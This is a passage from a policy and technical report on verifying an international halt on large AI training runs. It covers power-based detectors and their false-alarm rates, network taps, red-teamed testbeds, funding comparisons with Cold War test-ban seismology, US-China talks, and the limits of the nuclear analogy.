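The detector raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour. The detector raised no alarm during that half hour of inference, but a test that short cannot rule out a true rate of about six alarms an hour. A real operator would also run many models under changing loads, and inspectors would need a reference for all of them.

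Kimpson also tested the detector with faulty references. If inspectors leave out a permitted kind of work, the detector may raise false alarms that they would notice at once. In one test that left out idle time, it was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. Some other faults gave no such warning. One flawed reference made the detector miss all 188 episodes while raising no alarms on declared work. The absence of alarms therefore does not prove compliance. Inspectors would have to supervise the reference recordings, spread them over several days and regularly run known training to check that the detector still responded.

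An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which obliges inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation. The operator might have made a mistake or had a good reason to change the work.

### About 180 false alarms a year

Suppose an agreement covered 500 data centres and inspectors tested each one every day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. If every operator complied, they would still get

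500 × 365 × 0.001 ≈ 180 alarms a year.

Each would need an explanation or a visit. Their number is about 26 times the seven inspections a year that the United States wanted from the Soviet Union in 1963.

The 0.1 percent rate comes from the facility-power study, which combines measurements from many five-minute windows. With a separate test for each window and a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the same 500 sites would set off 1,440 false alarms a day. For each window, Kimpson and colleagues instead calculate p, roughly the share of windows without training that score at least as high, and convert it to 1/(2√p). This value averages 1 for a site that is not training and is usually larger for one that is. They multiply the values through the day and raise an alarm if the product reaches 1,000. If the windows are independent, a site that is not training has at most a 0.1 percent chance of ever reaching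 that threshold.

In 2,000 simulated days without a large hidden run, the test raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15 percent. With so few false alarms, the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.05 and 0.44 percent. Across 500 sites, that would mean about 90 to 800 false alarms a year.

Inspectors could respond to fewer false alarms by waiting for a second alarm within the same week. If false alarms were independent from day to day, a compliant site would have about a one in 48,000 chance of two in the same week. Across 500 such sites, that would happen about once every two years. The delay would do little harm because a large training run lasts for months.

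In practice, false alarms would probably not be independent. A compliant data centre that runs a regular batch job, or has equipment with a cycle close to one second, might trigger the alarm every day. Inspectors could visit once, find the cause and add it to a list of known innocent signals for that site, but the operator would then know which signals they had agreed to ignore. The number of sites with recurring false alarms would have to be measured, and it affects the number of visits far more than the difference between 0.1 and 0.15 percent.

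### No recordings from a real data centre

The 0.1 percent figure comes from simulated data centres. The simulation of training uses published measurements and a power model that other researchers built to study electricity grids. Those researchers could not check the model against whole facilities in any detail, because companies keep such data private. The simulation of inference has weaker support, because Kimpson and colleagues built it themselves from descriptions of how the software works and have not compared it with measured power.

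This gap is serious because the innocent signals determine the false-alarm rate. Inspectors could use a lower threshold and catch more training if real inference is steadier than the simulated kind, but they would face many more alarms if it is more rhythmic. Romney's error in 1959 was also partly a mistake about innocent events. The experts of 1958 had recordings of one real underground explosion, while the facility-power study has no recording of a real training run from the kind of meter it proposes. Such measurements are planned, but the equipment is not yet available.

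There has also been no independent replication. In the closest test to one, Kimpson applied Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers to his own recordings from the same model of chip. The classifier trained to resist disguises labelled all of the permitted prompt-reading as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4 percent of it but completely missed one form of hidden training. This was not a strict repeat, because the two studies processed their signals differently, but it shows that 97 percent accuracy on one set of recordings may not carry over to another, even on very similar hardware.

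The field is also small. Baker and Kulp both helped write the six-layer verification framework and sensor studies described here. Rahman works at MIRI, which campaigns for a halt. These ties don't make their results wrong, and they openly report where their own methods fail, but someone who doubts that verification can work, or who has no stake in an agreement, should repeat the experiments.

So far, the same researchers have usually designed both the disguise and the detector. Rahman and Tajdari used about 117 chip-hours in all. The attacks in Kimpson's study did not adapt to his detector, and he did not test the type of disguise that had worked best in earlier studies. A government could have a large team work on concealment for years and practise on thousands of chips. The detection rates against concealment are therefore best read as upper limits on what these detectors would achieve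 against such an opponent, though better detectors could exceed them.

AI researchers can get data more easily than the seismologists, who depended on nuclear explosions, because training runs are legal and happen all the time. A useful trial would record ordinary inference and training runs of known size at several data centres, owned by different companies and using different chips. One team would try to hide some of the runs, and another team that didn't know the schedule would try to find them. The main obstacle is getting companies to allow it.

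### A record of a data centre's traffic

Network taps would give inspectors something more specific to check than power readings, which are indirect evidence of what chips are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device would compute a hash of everything that passes, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data itself.

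The operator would keep the data and give the inspectors only the hashes. The inspectors could later pick some hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there would compare the data with the hashes to detect rewritten records, then re-run the declared work to check that it produced the recorded output. The inspectors would not see the data.

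The inspectors would need to check only a random sample of the records. If a share p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would find at least one with 96 percent probability, however much data the site handles.

This would fill some of the gaps that a power meter leaves. Re-running declared work reduces the uncertainty about hidden computation shown in the table above, and a fixed record would stop an operator from inventing a history afterwards. The taps also address the fear of espionage. With a splitter that divides the light in an optical fibre, the operator could watch a copy of everything sent to the inspectors and confirm that only hashes left the building. Neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other.

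A tap at the edge of the building is meant to stop the operator from secretly exporting the results of hidden training. It would not detect the training directly, and it cannot block exports completely. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, an operator with 200,000 chips could still smuggle out about 40 megabits a second within apparently normal output, enough to export a large model of one terabyte in under three days. They think engineers could prevent most of this leakage by making inference exactly repeatable, so that any unexplained difference would stand out. Recent work suggests that this is possible with little loss of speed.

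Taps inside the building could observe the computation itself. Baker and colleagues describe a version that records random samples of the data and code passing in and out of each chip. They say that tapping the links of individual chips would be very difficult, and that taps between servers would be easier to install but would show less. Scher and Thiergart point out that traffic patterns within a server may not be enough on their own to distinguish training from inference, because both spread work across the server's chips.

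All of this is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000 megabits a second. They cite existing equipment that does parts of the job at full speed, and expect a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The design also depends on inspectors having found every cable and on no data leaving the building by any other route. Inspectors would have to search and guard the site to establish both.

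## Research programmes on AI verification and what they could change in a negotiation

Turning these experiments into a monitoring system would take engineers, hardware and people paid to try to defeat it, and the field is short of all three. The Institute for Progress wrote in August 2026 that barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical AI verification, even on an optimistic count. More than 100 researchers and engineers attended a one-day workshop on the subject in May, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*. The figures are compatible because the workshop also covered related fields such as cryptography and secure chips.

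Nobody seems to have published a total for what funders spend on AI verification research. As a rough guess, 50 people at $400,000 each, including equipment, would cost $20 million a year. Vela's seismologists also had about $20 million a year in the 1960s, but that is worth about $200 million today because American prices have risen roughly tenfold. Before Vela, pure seismology received about $8 million in today's money. On these figures, funding for AI verification is closer to that of seismology before Vela than during it. AI verification may also need less money than Vela did, since researchers can test many of their methods on chips that companies already own.

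### A testbed with an independent red team

The most ambitious test under way belongs to Lucid Computing, a startup that works with Amodo. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers, with eight Nvidia H100 chips each, inside a government-funded research institute. The servers will run the institute's ordinary work while Lucid tries to verify three things:

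- **Where the chips are.** A small processor starts before the rest of the server, checks its basic software and confirms its identity. Auditors then check that identity against the server's physical location.
- **What they are doing.** The operator signs a list of jobs, and Lucid compares it with power and network readings.
- **Which model they are running.** Security features in the chips produce a signed report of the software and model in use, known as attestation.

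Another computer in the cluster cross-checks this evidence and issues a receipt. Each receipt incorporates the one before it, so an operator who altered an old receipt would break the chain.

The institute also supplies the red team, the specialists who will attack the system, and they write their test plan without showing it to Lucid. They intend to replace firmware, forge attestations, falsify power readings, open hidden network routes and tamper with the equipment. Lucid and the institute agree before testing begins on publication rules that require them to publish failures too.

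This arrangement corrects a weakness of the sensor studies, in which the same researchers usually designed both the disguise and the detector. The attackers still won't have the resources of a major government, and the institute is a willing host, unlike an operator hiding a training run.

The testbed is also very small, with no more chips than MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone keep without monitoring. Lucid acknowledges that nobody knows how to scale the system from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that the system cannot detect undeclared chips.

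Lucid aims to estimate computation from power use to within 10 percent. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 10 percent is the work of 10,000 chips. Those chips could complete a run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days, but would need three years to match GPT-6 Astra. Meeting the target would therefore help to enforce a halt on the largest runs, but not a limit as low as MIRI's.

Lucid Computing expects the project to take 18 months and has no results yet. It also offers researchers free access to a site in Sunnyvale, California, if they promise to publish their findings. Its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* describes one equipment cabinet there for testing power, network and physical checks, but AI chips are not guaranteed.

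Amodo is building a separate pilot on a rack of newer H200 chips. It combines network taps with software that checks declared work by running it again. According to Lucid's summary of Amodo's progress review of the field, the algorithms for re-running work have advanced considerably, but most of what is needed to deploy them is behind schedule, including secure computers for the re-runs and ways to confirm that nobody has bypassed a tap. When Lucid wrote, nobody had begun attacking a re-running system to find its weaknesses.

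*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, on MIRI's website, describes a way to make such a system easier to secure. Fast, complicated hardware would re-run the work, while much simpler devices would compare the results and control what information leaves. Each side could secure its own simple devices, so the two sides would not have to agree on a chip they both trusted.

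### Philanthropic, academic and public support

FAR.AI, a research organisation, held the May workshop with the Center for AI Safety. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, probably helped fund the workshop, since its logo appears on the cover image.

Governments have given much more money to other work on AI safety. In October the United Kingdom announced extra money for its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) gives the amount as 120 million euros, but its dollar conversion fits pounds, which would make it about $160 million. That is most of a year's spending on seismology under Vela at today's prices. Reid does not mention any share for verification, and being able to test what a model can do does not equip a laboratory to find out whether a foreign government is training one.

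The UN's Scientific Advisory Board has also studied AI verification. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a summary of the board's brief, says that verification features in chips would need substantial investment and international coordination. The board suggests jointly operated data centres as one way to check claims without exposing secrets.

American and Chinese academics have done a little joint work on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by American, Chinese and other researchers, draws on the two countries' past cooperation to study what they could verify jointly. This is the closest recent counterpart to the Group of Scientific Experts, whose seismologists, unlike these researchers, had a mandate from their governments.

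### Proposals for a state programme

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their letter rests on the claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to set the pace is a good response.

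Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress examined these claims nine days later. They found some evidence for rapid automation but thought the other two claims relied more on qualitative argument, and they noted that the letter did not justify any of the three in detail. They still thought the risks were serious enough to prepare for. Under their version of pacing, governments would set danger thresholds in advance, and if automated research crossed one, companies would move people and chips to safety work and to using existing AI. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today, so this proposal falls far short of a halt.

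Their proposals for verification research would suit either goal. They want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, to lead a consortium with industry. The table compares the main proposals with work governments did for test bans.

| Proposal | What it would provide | Closest test-ban counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Shared hardware testbeds | Chips that researchers can tamper with and break | Vela's trial arrays |
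| A contest between teams | Prizes for cheating undetected, or for proving that another team cheated | The decoupling experiments |
| A verifiable data centre | A full system running real work at a reasonable cost | The experts' trials of a world network |
| DARPA and National Science Foundation programmes | Working prototypes and basic science | Vela's research contracts |
| Better intelligence on foreign computing | A search for undeclared data centres | National technical means |

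The contest would fill the largest gap in the evidence by giving researchers examples of concealment from people with a reason to succeed, on many more chips than the experiments so far have used. Each team would get a cluster drawing less than a megawatt, enough for several hundred H100s, and would sign mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Teams could then win prizes by breaking an agreement without getting caught.

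Fist and his colleagues give prices for hardware but no overall budget for verification. A modern server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack can cost more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. Philanthropists could pay for a useful programme at those prices, but Fist and his colleagues think government involvement will probably be crucial, because officials can persuade competing companies to cooperate and know which limits they might want to negotiate.

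Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a verification project at one of the US Energy Department's national laboratories, and suggests Sandia, which already works on remote sensing and verification. The proposal is part of a plan for a scenario in which the US government takes over development of the most advanced AI. She would keep the verification team outside the main AI project, with less strict security clearances, so that it could work with foreign researchers.

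That separation also guards against conflicts of interest. In the test-ban disputes, the agencies that judged whether limits were verifiable also wanted to keep testing. A laboratory racing to build advanced AI would have a similar conflict if it judged whether a halt was verifiable.

A third country might do some of the verification. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes Australia for this role. Neither superpower would then have to rely entirely on its rival's equipment, although China might not regard a close American ally as neutral.

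### What governments had done by December 2026

Washington's main response has been a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which six companies signed with the White House in September. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, in early December officials and the companies set deadlines for carrying it out. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

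Auditors may improve safety and get companies used to keeping records that outsiders can check. But Beijing would have little reason to trust an auditor hired by an American company, and the accord sets no limit on training.

The United States and China have also agreed to a dialogue on AI. The White House announced it after a September summit in Washington as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The Chinese announcement calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" but otherwise closely matches the American one (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

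On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). An incident channel could also be useful under a later agreement, since monitors will produce false alarms and governments will need a quick way to ask about them.

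Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither account mentions a way to check the promise, and an outside observer would find it very hard to tell whether a person or a machine had made a particular military decision.

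None of these announcements mentions limits on training or joint verification research. Fist and his colleagues had recommended using talks with China to prepare verification measures. On the day he met Xi, Trump told other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports continuing friction over American restrictions on chip exports and says the two leaders are expected to meet again in Miami in December.

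### When a state would accept limits

A government deciding whether to accept a halt has to compare what it gains if everyone stops with what it risks. Put simply, it should accept if

V > q × L + S

Here V is the value of mutual restraint compared with having no agreement, q is the chance that the rival cheats undetected, L is the loss if that happens, and S is the harm from the secrets that monitoring reveals. The value of q is the chance that the rival tries to cheat multiplied by the chance that monitors miss it.

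Suppose two states each value mutual restraint at 10 points and would lose 40 points if the other cheated undetected. Each thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other will try to cheat.

| Monitoring | Chance of missing a violation | q | Expected loss | Cost of secrets | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's sensors | 60% | 30% | 12 | 1 | −3 |
| Better sensors | 20% | 10% | 4 | 2 | +4 |
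| Better sensors, plus inspectors who read company code | 10% | 5% | 2 | 9 | −1 |
| Better sensors whose readings give away more than expected | 20% | 10% | 4 | 7 | −1 |

With today's sensors, both states refuse to sign a halt agreement, although both would prefer a halt that everyone kept. Better sensors make the agreement worthwhile. Inspectors catch half of the violations that the sensors miss, but adding them makes the agreement fail because they learn too many secrets. The agreement also fails if the rival finds a way to extract more secrets from the sensor readings alone.

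The example leaves out deterrence. A state that expects to get caught is less likely to cheat, so better sensors would probably help more than the table suggests. But detection protects a state only if it comes early enough for that state to respond.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of this conflict between detection and secrecy. On their account, an agreement is possible only if the least monitoring one side requires is no more than the most the other can safely allow. The American and Soviet inspection numbers of 1963 did not meet this condition.

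According to the War on the Rocks article that applies their account to AI, monitors could learn from records of chips and their use how quickly a state can bring more computing power into service, where its bottlenecks are and which data centres support the military. Even a series of brief reports that a company had complied could reveal how often it runs experiments. A government would also have to consider what its rival might learn years later by using better AI to analyse stored records.

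The article proposes designing systems so that the inspected side can verify exactly what inspectors collect, keep and disclose. The network tap that lets an operator watch everything leaving the building is an attempt to do this. In the invented example, reducing the harm of revealing secrets from 9 to 4 would raise the value of the agreement with inspectors from −1 to +4, without improving detection. Research on protecting secrets can therefore make an agreement possible, just as better sensors can. The article warns that nobody yet knows whether such protection would work against a government.

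### What research can and cannot change

The best argument for funding this research is that it gives governments an option they lack. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in Import AI (2026) that the Institute for Progress recommendations would give countries "more moves" as AI becomes more powerful. The research could be worth funding even if it is unlikely to lead to an agreement. Five years of research at Vela's scale would cost about $1 billion. Assuming a 1 in 20 chance of making a useful agreement possible, the research would pay for itself if that agreement was worth more than $20 billion. Someone who thinks a halt would do more harm than good would reject this calculation, but might still want better tools for enforcing narrower limits.

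Verification tools prepared in advance would help most if a serious AI accident or a change of leadership suddenly made both governments willing to negotiate, much as the tested seismic network design helped in the 1990s.

Research cannot create that willingness. The War on the Rocks article makes this point about verification in general and explains that the leading state may be especially reluctant because, if a temporary lead in AI could become a lasting advantage, it would give up more by stopping than the state behind it would. In the invented example, a leader who valued mutual restraint at only 1 point would refuse even if sensors caught every violation, because the 2 points of lost secrets would exceed the gain.

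The Institute for Progress plan calls for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead, and for verification measures to discuss with China. These two goals are in tension. According to the plan, a longer lead would give Washington more time and leverage, but it could also make Washington less interested in a deal and Beijing more suspicious of one.

Some people oppose a halt mainly because they expect China to continue in secret. Good evidence that monitors would catch a violation should matter to them, but it would not persuade people who see little danger in AI or want to win the race.

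Governments may also be able to reach a smaller agreement sooner. The War on the Rocks article describes one in which each side would declare its large training runs and let the other monitor them, with no cap on capability. The benefit would be smaller, but a hidden run would also do less harm because neither side would have given up its own training. If the agreement were worth 5 points to each side and an undetected violation took away 10, each side would come out 1 point ahead with today's sensors in the example.

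Governments could also use research as a reason to wait, as some American officials hoped to do with CORRTEX in the 1980s. An AI company or government that opposed a halt could support verification research for years while insisting that the tools were never good enough. The Institute for Progress partly allows for this by asking intelligence agencies to prepare for a deal reached before the new tools are ready.

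Governments could leave less room for delay by stating in advance how reliable the tools must be. Lucid has done this for its own testbed, and the proposed consortium would set goals and dates for the whole field. Such standards would not bind a government with other objections, just as meeting Washington's 1963 standard did not bring a full test ban.

Whether a government gives researchers access is probably a better test of its intentions than whether it funds their work, as the White House's refusal to support seismic stations in the Soviet Union suggests. AI researchers now need recordings from working data centres and trials with Chinese colleagues. A government that funded more studies while blocking both would prolong the doubts it cites as its reason for waiting.

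## Where the comparison fails for software and dual-use chips

Even if governments gave researchers full access to working data centres, verifying an AI halt would raise problems that seismologists never had. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats three differences between AI and nuclear weapons that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison described in 2023. Private companies lead AI development, AI is digital and can advance in small laboratories, and it changes so fast that a treaty may be out of date before diplomats finish it.

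Private ownership is the difference that matters least for verification. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already inspects private nuclear power companies. AI's digital nature and speed are harder to deal with. Hatz replies to critics of the nuclear comparison that such differences can make it more useful, since we learn something by finding out why a nuclear method would fail for AI.

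### A signal the operator can change

Every underground nuclear explosion sends out some seismic waves, even if the tester chooses the rock or digs a cavity. Comparing surface-wave magnitude (Ms) with body-wave magnitude (mb) also works for the same physical reasons today as it did in the 1960s. The regular rise and fall in power use during AI training, however, depends on how engineers schedule the work. Chips exchange results every round because this trains a model well, but engineers have commercial reasons to look for other methods.

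MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* already describes a training method in which groups of chips exchange far less data than usual. This threatens the assumption behind bandwidth limits, that large-scale training needs fast connections. A discriminant for AI training could therefore stop working when training methods change, so inspectors would have to keep retesting it.

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, make a broader objection. They say nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check against objective standards. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable way to detect that an AI system will cause harm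 before it does so.

The comparison fails for predicting what a model will do, but a halt based on compute does not require that prediction. Inspectors would count chips and estimate how much computation the chips had done, and both tasks are closer to physical measurement. AI inspectors would still lack one useful kind of evidence, because uranium enrichment scatters distinctive particles that can be found some distance away, and Baker knows of no obvious equivalent for AI.

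The operator's control over the signal can also help inspectors. Seismologists could not change the signals earthquakes produced, but a treaty could require operators to make permitted AI work easy to recognise. It could require slow connections between groups of chips or, as under the hardwired pause, chips that are impractical for training. An operator who broke these rules would have to explain why, even if inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing.

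### Missiles, fermenters and data centres

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare 24 weapons technologies to explain why some are easier to control by treaty than others. They rate each technology on distinguishability, which is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to see more when distinguishability is low, and what they see gives away more secrets when integration is high.

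| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: inspections could reveal too much, but states need fewer of them |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: states need close inspection, and can often accept it | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: a "dead zone" where agreements nearly always fail |

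The War on the Rocks article on AI verification uses this work to compare missiles with biotechnology. Missile silos are large, fixed and visible from satellites. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may contain commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. The article places frontier AI computing somewhere between the two. A large data centre is as visible as a missile base, but the computation inside can be as hard to interpret as the contents of a fermenter.

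Vaynman and Volpe use four criteria to judge how easily a technology's military and civilian uses can be told apart: its physical properties, how people develop it, how they deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from civilian to military use. Data centres do badly on most of these. Companies and armed forces can use the same chips in similar buildings, and an operator can switch from a permitted job to a forbidden one by loading different software.

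In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe put AI itself in the dead zone. They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware.

A halt avoids part of this problem because it would apply to civilian and military training alike. Inspectors would need to know whether a training run was too large, but not what it was for. Test bans worked the same way. Baker notes that a separate American-Soviet treaty also limited the size of peaceful nuclear explosions, and the 1996 treaty bans them altogether. But peaceful explosions never became important to any large economy, whereas a halt on training could cost companies and their customers a great deal.

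Such a rule also does nothing about integration. A seismograph in Norway learns almost nothing about a Soviet test site except that something exploded there. An inspector in a data centre may be standing next to machines that handle bank records, medical research and military intelligence. Missile inspections and the IAEA's work are better precedents for this than seismology, and Baker found several cases in which governments had accepted similar risks:

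- The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.
- American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while a soft cover hid their design.
- States let IAEA inspectors and cameras near sensitive centrifuges. The agency said in 1998 that nobody had substantiated a single leak of its inspection data.

These examples show that inspectors can work close to secrets without learning them. They are less helpful where the secret is itself the evidence. Inspectors can count warheads by their outlines under covers, but to check a company's training method they have to examine the method or trust a machine to do so.

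Some of the compromises would also work badly for AI. A 1991 American-Soviet missile treaty let either side suspend nearly all monitoring while it dispersed its forces in a crisis. A similar exemption in MIRI's draft agreement would be dangerous even if it lasted only a day, because a large data centre could reach the training limit overnight.

### More capability from the same compute

A kiloton of explosive energy was the same in 1996 as in 1958. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is also a fixed quantity, but researchers keep finding ways to get more capability from it. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C operations to train today will take

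C / gᵗ

operations after t years. With threefold yearly gains, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ / 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, after three years. With sixfold gains it would take 10²⁴ / 6³, or about 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Both rates are illustrative assumptions. The true rate is hard to measure because it depends on which capability one measures and whether one counts better training data as well as better algorithms. It may also depend on the size of the run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Aaron Scher of MIRI, cites work showing that several of the most important improvements help by different amounts at small and large scales. If an improvement works mainly in large runs, a cheater with a small hidden cluster would gain less from it than these calculations suggest.

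A halt would probably slow progress too. Scher guesses that if frontier research became illegal, effort would fall to 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Progress might fall by less than effort if the remaining researchers concentrated on the most promising ideas, or if AI systems did much of their work.

The table shows how much the pace affects the compute needed after three years, and how long the run would then take on the 16 H100 chips that MIRI's draft would let anyone keep without monitoring. Today such a run would take about five years on those chips.

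| Progress during the halt | If gains were threefold a year before | If gains were sixfold a year before |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, 10 weeks | 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, 8 days |
| A third as fast | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, 20 months | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, 10 months |
| A tenth as fast | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, 3½ years | 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, 3 years |

If progress doesn't slow, the unmonitored cluster becomes a serious problem within three years, but if progress is a tenth as fast, the limit still works fairly well.

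Governments could lower the limit as methods improved, and Baker suggests that any such threshold should change over time. But a lower limit would cover more innocent work and require monitors to find smaller hidden clusters. *Is a pause enforceable?* estimates that enforcement probably fails at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A capability like Astra's now takes about 100,000 of them four months, but after a tenfold gain in efficiency it would take only 10,000 for the same time. That gain would take about two years if efficiency tripled each year, or about 15 months if it grew sixfold each year. If a halt slowed progress to a third of its pace, those times would lengthen to about six years and four years.

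The breakdown point is uncertain. According to the paper behind that estimate, monitors could not rule out hidden facilities with full confidence even at 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents.

A government that finishes a forbidden model can also store copies in many places, and inspectors who arrive later can't be sure of finding them all. Nuclear weapon designs are easy to copy too, but the IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium because obtaining them is the hardest step in making a bomb. Inspectors could concentrate on chips in a similar way, since a stolen or hidden model is useless without chips to run it. That approach works less well as models become able to do more on fewer chips.

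### Verifying limits on research

Test bans did not restrict weapons research, and the United States increased its funding for that research in return for giving up test explosions. MIRI thinks a lasting AI halt would have to restrict research, because better methods would otherwise gradually make the limit on compute ineffective. Scher's paper lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions.

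| Target | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spies, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | AI systems may replace the people who could inform |
| Known AI organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, advance approval of research plans | Nobody can reliably predict where a line of research will lead |
| Registered chips | 5 | Checks for new training methods, monitoring of what people ask models to do | Unregistered chips escape them |
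| Spread of methods and models | 3 | Better security for algorithms, data and trained models | Company security is unlikely to stop a well-resourced state |

Many of these methods have precedents. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors permanently at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The US financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests that AI whistleblowers could also receive asylum for their families.

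Other methods are much weaker. Scientists have not established that lie detectors work for screening. Restricting chips to approved models would resemble copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states request an inspection of any site at short notice, but no state has ever done so. Scher also classes five of the 28 methods, such as teaching researchers the rules, as not really verification.

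Scher's most damaging concession is about small experiments. Researchers developed around half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s. Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable, and MIRI's draft would leave clusters up to twice as large unmonitored. He regards secret data centres as the hardest problem overall, because people could use them to run both experiments and AI systems that do the research.

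In reply, Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips. The number of people who can advance the frontier is also fairly small, plausibly tens of thousands. That small number helps verification only as long as people do the research. Once AI systems can do it, a secret project will still need chips but will need few people who could expose it. However, governments would also face fewer legal objections to monitoring AI systems than to monitoring people.

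Some of these methods would be harmful even if they worked. Scher warns that governments could use them for surveillance, political repression or suppressing legitimate research. Seismographs don't carry this risk. A government that already monitors its scientists closely might accept these rules more readily than a democracy would, which could make the rules hard to negotiate.

Scher is unsure how easy it would be to verify restrictions on research. Seismologists could estimate the smallest explosion they would probably detect, but nobody can give a comparable figure for banned research. The strongest argument for restricting research is that the law and the fear of exposure would slow progress enough to keep the limit on compute useful.

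### Training spread over many small sites

A nuclear tester cannot learn the same things from 150 explosions of 1 kt as from one of 150 kt, but AI developers can, in principle, divide a training run among many small groups of chips and combine the results over the internet. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish between a company spreading a run over several of its own clusters and volunteers contributing computing power to a shared run. They warn that either could make training harder to detect and shut down.

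Training spread over a few large data centres should still be fairly easy to find, but a network of small sites is harder to find. MIRI's draft counted chips as one cluster if they worked together over a network, so it already banned splitting a run among sites below the 16-chip limit. That ban would be hard to enforce, because someone could collect thousands of chips in secret, keep each site below the limit, and deny everything if inspectors found one of the sites.

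The drafters had hoped that slow connections would prevent this. They set the threshold at 25 gigabits a second, which is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concludes from a literature review and a simulation that the threshold was not enough to prevent it.

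It proposes a second test for registration, under which owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory matters because a chip has to hold at least part of the model while training it, and some chips have far more memory for their computing power than an H100 does. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and require five times as many sites.

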